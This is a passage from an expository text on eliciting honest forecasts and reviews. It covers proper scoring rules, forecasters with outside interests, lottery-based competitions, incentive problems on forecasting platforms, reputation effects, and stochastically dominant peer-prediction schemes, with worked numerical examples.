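In research on political beliefs, for example, Democrats and Republicans often report very different probabilities that a candidate will win. They may really disagree, or they may hold similar beliefs and exaggerate in favour of their own side (Tsakas 2021, *Identification of misreported beliefs*). Someone deciding whether to regulate misinformation would want to know which it is.

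### Separating beliefs from values

Two papers from 1999, one by Karni and one by Jaffray and Karni, proposed mechanisms for this case. If the forecaster's utility has an upper and a lower limit, her reports approach her beliefs as the payments grow without bound, but no payer can afford such payments. Jaffray and Karni also suggested first eliciting her hidden financial stakes and then correcting for them. That could work for the analyst with shares, but not for the wife, who has no hidden stake to reveal.

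Tsakas tries only to find out whether a person overstates or understates her belief. The payer needs an action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign. Suppose a Democrat has reported her candidate's chances under the binarized scoring rule. The payer then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, she gets the prize and the campaign gets the donation if the coin lands heads, and neither gets anything if it lands tails. In the second, she gets the prize if the coin lands heads, and the campaign gets the donation if it lands tails.

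Whichever toss she chooses, the campaign gets the donation half the time, so her choice can't affect the election. If the prize is worth more to her after a win, she prefers the first toss, because she then receives the prize only when a win is more likely. Choosing the first toss therefore shows that she overstated her candidate's chances, and choosing the second shows that she understated them, while an honest reporter is indifferent between the two.

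The incentive to choose carefully is weak. Suppose the donation raises the candidate's chances from 50% to 55%, which is more than most donations could do. Someone who values money twice as much after a win would then gain less than 2% of the prize's value by choosing the toss she prefers.

The later method from Tsakas recovers the belief itself. It uses a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is related to the event but doesn't matter to the forecaster once she knows how the event turned out. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise receives a placebo. His wife thinks he has a 0.3 chance of recovering with the placebo and 0.6 with the drug. The payer asks her two questions:

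- If he recovers, how likely is it that he received the drug?
- If he doesn't recover, how likely is it that he received the drug?

The payer scores the first answer only if the man recovers and the second only if he doesn't. Each score is therefore payable after just one of the two outcomes, so her value of money in that outcome multiplies the whole score and doesn't affect her best answer. She reports 0.667 and 0.364. The payer knows that these must average to 0.5 when weighted by her overall probability of recovery, x:

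0.667x + 0.364(1 − x) = 0.5.

This gives x = 0.45. She thinks a recovered patient has a one-third chance of having received the placebo, so her probability of recovery with the placebo is 0.45 × (1/3) / 0.5 = 0.3. She gives him the same chance of recovering without the trial.

The method assumes that, once she knows whether he recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This replaces the assumption that she values money equally in both outcomes, and it is easier to believe unless the drug has side effects. But the proxy has to be closely related to the event. If she thought the drug raised his chances only from 0.30 to 0.34, an error of one percentage point in her second answer could make the payer infer 0.12 instead of 0.30. With the stronger drug, the same error would make him infer 0.29.

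### An interest in the payer's decision

Forecasters may also care about what the payer does with their forecasts. An earlier section showed how forecasters with no such interest can raise their scores by steering the payer's decision, because he sees only the results of the action he takes. Craig Boutilier avoids this problem in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* by assuming that the payer observes the forecast event whatever he decides.

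In his example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case he will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster reports a probability of at least 0.4, and the owner then gives her $10. She is also paid by the quadratic score, which gives $100 for a perfect forecast. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.2, reporting 0.4 lowers her average score by $4 but gains her $10. She earns more on average by lying whenever her belief is between about 0.08 and 0.4.

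Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which pays a proper score minus whatever the payer's decision is worth to the forecaster. Here the mayor pays the quadratic score and deducts $10 if he rents the hall. The deduction cancels the owner's gift, so the forecaster ends up with the quadratic score and reports honestly. Boutilier proves that every proper payment for such a forecaster has this form.

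The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance. He only has to promise to deduct the value of whatever decision he makes, and she has to be able to check later what he did. Keeping the threshold secret without the deduction would weaken her incentive to lie but not remove it.

The forecaster may refuse to take part if her outside interest is large. Suppose the gift is $90 and she believes the chance of rain is 0.5. An honest forecast earns her $75 on average, and the mayor then deducts $90, so she expects to pay him $15. If she thinks he will rent the hall without her advice, she can refuse to forecast and keep the full $90. Adding $15 to every payment makes taking part at least as good for her as refusing, whatever she believes about the weather. The mayor might do better to consult someone who has less at stake or who wants the same decisions as he does.

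The hardest requirement is that the payer know, in dollars, what each decision is worth to the forecaster under each outcome. If the mayor deducts $10 when the gift is really $12, she still gains $2 by getting him to rent the hall. She then lies if her belief is below the threshold by less than 0.14. Boutilier shows that limited uncertainty about the forecaster's interests causes limited harm, because she lies only near the threshold, where the payer is almost indifferent between his options. The payer can reduce the harm further by choosing a score that penalises misreports most heavily near the threshold.

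### Contests that reward only the winner

Most forecasting competitions rank people by their scores and give prizes to those at the top. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has probability 0.6, and the one with the better quadratic score wins. If both report 0.6, they tie and each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61, she wins whenever the event happens, which gives her a 60% chance. Her rival then has a reason to report a higher number. Once both report 1, neither can gain by changing, since a lower report wins only 40% of the time.

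According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), Lichtendahl and Winkler found in 2007 that two forecasters who earn a proper score plus a bonus for beating each other typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Even a tiny bonus can have this effect. If a perfect forecast earns $100, a forecaster who believes 0.6 but reports 0.61 loses one cent on average and raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, so any bonus above ten cents makes the change worthwhile.

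Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, described doing something similar. He modelled each team's chances and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A contest has only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must give her the same chance of winning. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

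1/n + (1/n)·[S(rᵢ, x) − the average score of the other forecasters],

where S is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, rᵢ is her report and x is the outcome. These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. She can't affect the other forecasters' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. Two honest forecasters who both believe 0.6 each win half the time. If one of them reports 1, her expected score falls by 0.16 and her chance of winning falls to 42%.

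When there are several events, the organiser averages these probabilities across them. Honesty is then strictly best whatever the other forecasters do and however the events are related. Risk aversion doesn't matter because there is a single fixed prize. But the proof assumes that forecasters care only about winning the prize, and that they submit all their reports before the first event resolves. The score must also have upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic score.

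The main drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster facing the worst possible rivals wins only 2% of the time. Misreporting by ten percentage points on every question lowers an entrant's chance by 0.01 percentage points, an expected loss of $100 if the prize is $1 million.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but the number needed can be large. Suppose one of two forecasters knows every true probability and the other is always wrong by 20 percentage points. The better one wins each lottery with probability 0.52, so her chance of taking the prize is about 66% after 100 events and 90% after 1,000.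 For honesty to be her best strategy, each forecaster must also believe that the outcome of one event, and other people's reports on it, carry no information about the other events.

### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated how much a forecaster could gain by distorting her reports in a small tournament. A perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions about continuous quantities, under the scoring rule Metaculus used. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when honest, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast in the best way they found, and 17.3% when she distorted two. They ran 5,000 simulations for each strategy, so the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller in tournaments with about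 ten or more questions.

They also found that Good Judgment Open's version of the Brier score wasn't proper. The platform averaged a forecaster's error over the life of each question, so an early forecast counted for more if the question resolved early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. By the weighted-outcome formula, someone who believes the chance is 10% should start by reporting 74%.

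One highly ranked forecaster on a related platform, CSET-Foretell, openly reasoned similarly. On a question about antitrust lawsuits, he wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while the question could resolve No only in about five years, when he probably wouldn't care about the points.

Concern for rank also affects what forecasters share and which questions they answer. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he now posted fewer comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for him not to share. Sempere and Lawsen also show that someone who wants a good average Brier score should skip hard questions. If her average squared error is 0.09, any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% will worsen it on average, even if she knows that probability exactly. If she skips these questions, the payer gets no forecast from her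 where the outcome is most uncertain.

### Reputation

Professional forecasters often care more about appearing well informed to clients and employers than about winning a prize. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that this concern can pull forecasts towards the consensus, while a contest pushes them away from it.

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, but a forecaster's private research points to 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume she is honest can work out from this that her research pointed to 4%, and they will later judge the research by how close that figure came to actual inflation. She expects inflation to be 3%, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, which would be her honest forecast if it had.

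Clients who understand this motive will adjust for it, which gives her a reason to distort her forecast further. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that she can't convey all her information in equilibrium, although clients may still learn something rough, such as whether her research pointed above or below the consensus.

In a contest where the closest forecast wins, the same forecaster has a reason to forecast above 3%. Fewer rivals make forecasts far from the consensus, so she is less likely to share the win if inflation turns out to be high.

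Forecasts by members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, may show both patterns. Nakazono reported in 2013 that the governors tended to forecast close to the previous consensus and the other members far from it, and concluded that both groups behaved strategically. But honest forecasters with different information could also produce this pattern, and the members who aren't governors run regional banks with their own research staff. A member who wants higher rates may also overstate inflation to persuade her colleagues, regardless of the effect on her reputation.

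## Schemes for cases where both assumptions fail

Peer-based payments don't require an observed outcome, but under most of them honesty is only guaranteed to earn the highest average score. People often care about something other than the average. A platform may give a bonus to workers who pass a cutoff, students care about letter grades, and risk-averse workers dislike variable pay. Theorists still mostly judge schemes by the average. For example, *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) defines a truthful scheme by expected payment, and proves that payments like Kong's determinant need at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers.

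### How a bonus can reward a lie

In the running example of peer prediction, a user who says "good" scores 0.887 if her peer says "good" and 0.560 if he says "bad". If she says "bad", she scores 0.653 if he says "good" and 0.831 if he says "bad". After a bad experience, she thinks her peer will say "good" with probability 0.411, so honestly saying "bad" gives her the higher average score.

Suppose the platform ignores the exact score and pays a $10 bonus to anyone who scores at least 0.85. Only users who say "good" can score that high, so a user who had a bad experience has a 41% chance of the bonus if she lies and no chance if she is honest. If the threshold is lowered to 0.6, saying "bad" always earns the bonus, so users have a reason to say it even after a good experience. Honesty is best only if the threshold is above 0.653 and no higher than 0.831.

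Miller and colleagues suggested reducing the risk to users by averaging their scores over many peers. A user's score then no longer depends on which peer she is matched with, but it still depends on whether the product is good, which she doesn't know. With very many peers, a user who says "good" scores 0.82 if the product is good and 0.66 if it is bad, while a user who says "bad" scores 0.69 or 0.78 respectively. If the bonus requires 0.8, a user with a bad experience still has a 22% chance of earning it by lying and no chance if she is honest.

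### Stochastic dominance

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard. When her peers are honest, a user should have at least as good a chance of reaching every score level by being honest as by lying:

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(score from lying ≥ t), for every level t.

Honesty has first-order stochastic dominance over lying if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every score level. No threshold bonus can then make lying more profitable, because each bonus depends only on the chance of reaching one level. Any utility function that rises with the score is equivalent to a collection of bonuses at different levels, so honesty also maximises expected utility for everyone who prefers higher scores. Conversely, if lying gives a better chance of reaching some level, a bonus at that level makes lying more profitable.

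A payment with only two levels meets this standard whenever honesty maximises the average payment. Let the levels be L and H, with H the larger, and let w be the chance of receiving H. The average payment is L + w(H − L), so the strategy with the highest average also has the highest w. No other chance matters, because everyone receives at least L and nobody receives more than H.

Under a scheme that pays a dollar for agreement, a user receives either a dollar or nothing. Honesty dominates in the running example because a user always thinks her peer is more likely than not to share her experience. It doesn't dominate when the maker has a strong reputation, because honesty then doesn't even maximise her average payment.

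### Why other peer schemes fall short

Correlated Agreement rewards agreement about the same product and penalises agreement between answers about different products. Suppose two people review two products, and the payer uses each product once for the reward and once for the penalty. In the running example, an honest user's average score is 1 with probability 19%, −1 with probability 7%, and 0 otherwise. A user who always says "good" scores 0 every time. If the platform closes the accounts of people with negative scores, always saying "good" is safer than answering honestly.

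The payer can fix this for yes-or-no questions by using one product only for the reward and the other only for the penalty. A user who always says "good" has a 25% chance of scoring 1 and a 25% chance of scoring −1. An honest user is more likely to score 1 (31%) and less likely to score −1 (18.5%). Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty always dominates in this version, but they give a counterexample for questions with three possible answers.

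Another scheme, the peer truth serum, pays for agreement in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the running example, matching on "bad" pays the most. A user who always says "bad" gets this payment 45% of the time, compared with 26.5% for an honest user. Always saying "bad" earns less on average than honesty, but a bonus for the top score would lead a user to do it.

Schemes based on mutual information, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's, have similar problems. Under one such scheme, Kong's determinant payment, with two groups of five products, honest users in the running example receive a negative payment about 31% of the time, while a user who always says "good" receives exactly zero. In other versions, which estimate mutual information directly from the answers, a user whose experiences were all good earns zero for reporting them honestly,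 because identical answers can't show any relationship with her peer's. Inventing a few bad experiences gives her some chance of a positive score.

### Turning peer scores into lottery tickets

If a score S always lies between known limits, the payer can award a fixed prize with probability

(S − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

The scheme then has only two possible payments, and the chance of receiving the larger one rises linearly with the average score. Miller and colleagues proposed this in 2004 for risk-averse users, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it makes honesty dominant for any truthful scheme with bounded scores. In the running example, with one score from Correlated Agreement, an honest user receives the larger payment 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a user who always says "good".

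The drawback is that the result depends less on effort. Zhang and colleagues measure this dependence by sensitivity, which is the rate at which the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. Suppose a user reviews 100 products and her score is the percentage of answers that match her peer's. If she works properly on all of them, she averages 63, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Guessing on a fifth of them lowers her average by 2.5 points, about half a standard deviation.

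A single lottery ticket based on that score would win 63% of the time with full effort and 60.5% of the time with the guesses. But a prize that she either wins or loses has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, so the same 2.5-point drop is only a twentieth of a standard deviation. In general, converting an agreement score over n questions into one ticket divides its sensitivity by √n.

Zhang and colleagues recover some of the loss by splitting the questions into K separate groups and awarding a ticket for each. The user's final score is the share of tickets that win. Honesty remains dominant because it is dominant for each ticket and the groups are independent. Sensitivity is √K times that of a single ticket of the same kind.

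### Enforced agreement

Their other proposal, enforced agreement, doesn't need lottery tickets. The payer decides in advance how many of a user's answers should be "good". If she gives too many, he changes a random selection of them to "bad" before scoring, and if she gives too few, he does the reverse. He then scores her on how many of the resulting answers match her peer's.

Suppose a reviewer rates ten products, seven of which seem good to her, and the target is five "good" answers. If she reports honestly, the payer changes two of her seven "good" answers, and she expects 5.76 matches. If she instead says "good" about four of those seven and one of the other three, she meets the target herself but expects only 5.25 matches. Such a lie replaces answers with others that are less likely to match, so it lowers her chance of reaching any given number of matches.

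For yes-or-no questions, this works with any target, as long as the peer is more likely to give an answer when the user has seen the same thing, so the payer doesn't need to know the base rate. Honesty is at least as good as every lie, but not always strictly better. For example, the user loses nothing by changing two of her seven "good" answers herself, since the payer would have changed two anyway.

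Zhang and colleagues show that, with three possible answers, honesty dominates only when the chance that a peer gives a given answer is the same whichever of the other two answers the user saw.

The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the running example with 100 products. Sensitivity here is the number of standard deviations by which a user's average score would fall if she guessed every answer.

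| Scheme | What dominance requires | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A peer's likeliest answer is always the user's own | 2.6 |
| Enforced agreement, with a target of 55 "good" | Two possible answers, positively correlated | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum, one ticket per product | Known base rates, and answers that make the same answer from a peer more likely | 2.3 |
| Correlated Agreement, one ticket per two products | Knowing which pairs of answers are positively correlated | 0.9 |
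| Agreement, one ticket for all 100 products | The same as for agreement | 0.3 |

### Simulated comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compared the schemes by simulation, using two sets of real labels to estimate how workers' answers are related. In one, 18 people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. In the other, 110 people chose among four labels for the sentiment of 300 tweets. The simulations measure how well each scheme detects effort, but they can't show how people would respond to it.

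With 100 yes-or-no questions, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the dominant schemes unless the base rate was within about three percentage points of 50%, where the peer truth serum with tickets did better. The peer truth serum with tickets was also the most sensitive dominant scheme for the tweets, where enforced agreement's guarantee does not hold.

In a calculation for 50 workers who each label 50 items, a bonus for scores above a fixed bar, combined with enforced agreement, motivated the workers for a smaller total payment than any of the other schemes, including those that pay in proportion to a score. Its advantage grew with the level of effort the payer wanted. These totals don't include any extra pay needed to make the job worth taking.

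The payer must fix the bar in advance. If the payer instead rewards the top quarter of workers, dominance no longer guarantees honesty, because lying can change how a worker's score is related to her rivals' scores. Suppose a rival is equally likely to score 0, 1 or 2. In those three cases, a worker would score 2.1, 0.1 and 1.1 respectively if she were honest, and 1, 2 and 0 if she lied. Her honest scores dominate, but she would beat the rival in only one case by being honest, compared with two by lying.

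### Payments for rankings

Dominance doesn't always reduce sensitivity. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) study people who rank items, such as conference submissions. A reviewer earns 1 for each pair of papers she and a peer rank in the same order and loses 1 for each pair they rank in opposite orders.

Honesty dominates if nobody has a prior reason to favour one paper over another, and each reviewer is more likely to see two papers in their true order than in reverse. To prove this, Chen and colleagues turn a false ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring papers that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison, and the other reviewer is more likely to agree with the corrected order.

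In simulations with two standard ranking models, this payment was more sensitive than any alternative tested. In a test on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the original rankings generally earned more than random ones, but didn't dominate them at every score level.

Dominance can fail if peers rank only some of the papers and the payer adds up their scores. Suppose a reviewer thinks the order is A, B, C. One reliable peer compares A with B, another compares A with C, and a third, who is guessing, compares B with C. The honest ranking disagrees with both reliable peers if A is really the worst paper, as it is in two of the possible orders. The false ranking B, A, C disagrees with both only if the true order is C, A, B. A reviewer who reports honestly is therefore more likely to get the lowest payment than one who reports B, A, C. The payer can avoid this by scoring each reviewer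 against one peer chosen at random.

### What dominance leaves open

All these guarantees assume honest peers, so users may still be tempted to collude by all saying "good". Under enforced agreement, the payer's choice of target affects this temptation. Suppose the maker has a strong reputation, so that 75% of experiences are good, and each user reviews 100 products. With a target of 75 "good" answers, honest users average about 67 matches, while users who all say "good" get 75. With a target of 50, honest users average 53 matches and colluding users get 50. The most sensitive target is usually close to the base rate, so a payer who chooses it may make collusion more attractive.

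Reviewers who rank papers could all submit the order in which the papers appear. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the papers separately for each reviewer. Honest rankings then earn the highest average payment, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings. But shuffling doesn't stop reviewers from ranking papers by the authors' institutions, a cue they all share.

Dominance works for some people who don't maximise expected utility. People who weight probabilities as in rank-dependent utility still prefer a dominant score. So does someone who has a range of beliefs about her peers and judges each option by its worst case, provided honesty dominates under every belief in the range. But people have to recognise the better option, and in a study by Danz and colleagues, most of those who chose among lottery tickets didn't.

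### Logarithmic payments in markets without an outcome

Self-resolving markets pay traders for moving the forecast towards the last report. Srinivasan and colleagues' theorem about these markets assumes that traders are risk-neutral. The example below is calculated from their payment formula and is not one of their results.

Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and a trader believes the probability is 0.75. She thinks there is a 78% chance that the last report will be 0.95 and a 22% chance that it will be 0.05, and she ignores her own influence on that report.

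| Her report | Payment if the last report is 0.95 | Payment if it is 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | −1.50 | 0.04 |

Honest reporting has the highest average payment but doesn't dominate other reports. If her employer pays a bonus for earning at least 0.4, she has a 78% chance of getting the bonus if she reports 0.9 and no chance if she reports 0.75. If he fires traders who lose more than 0.5, she should report 0.6. The same problem arises when the payer observes the outcome of a yes-or-no event and pays a strictly proper score in money. A higher report raises the payment if the event happens and lowers it if it doesn't, so no report dominates another.

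Lottery tickets would solve this if the payments had limits, but logarithmic payments can be infinitely negative. Miller and colleagues note that the logarithmic score has a lowest value when only finitely many reports are possible. A market organiser could similarly restrict reports to between 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps every payment between about −4.6 and 4.6. The trader would then win the prize 51.4% of the time by reporting honestly and 50% of the time by leaving the forecast alone, so she would have little reason to do research. In a long market, the forecast might also reach one of the limits. Traders with different signals would then make the same report, but the theorem requires different signals to lead to different reports.
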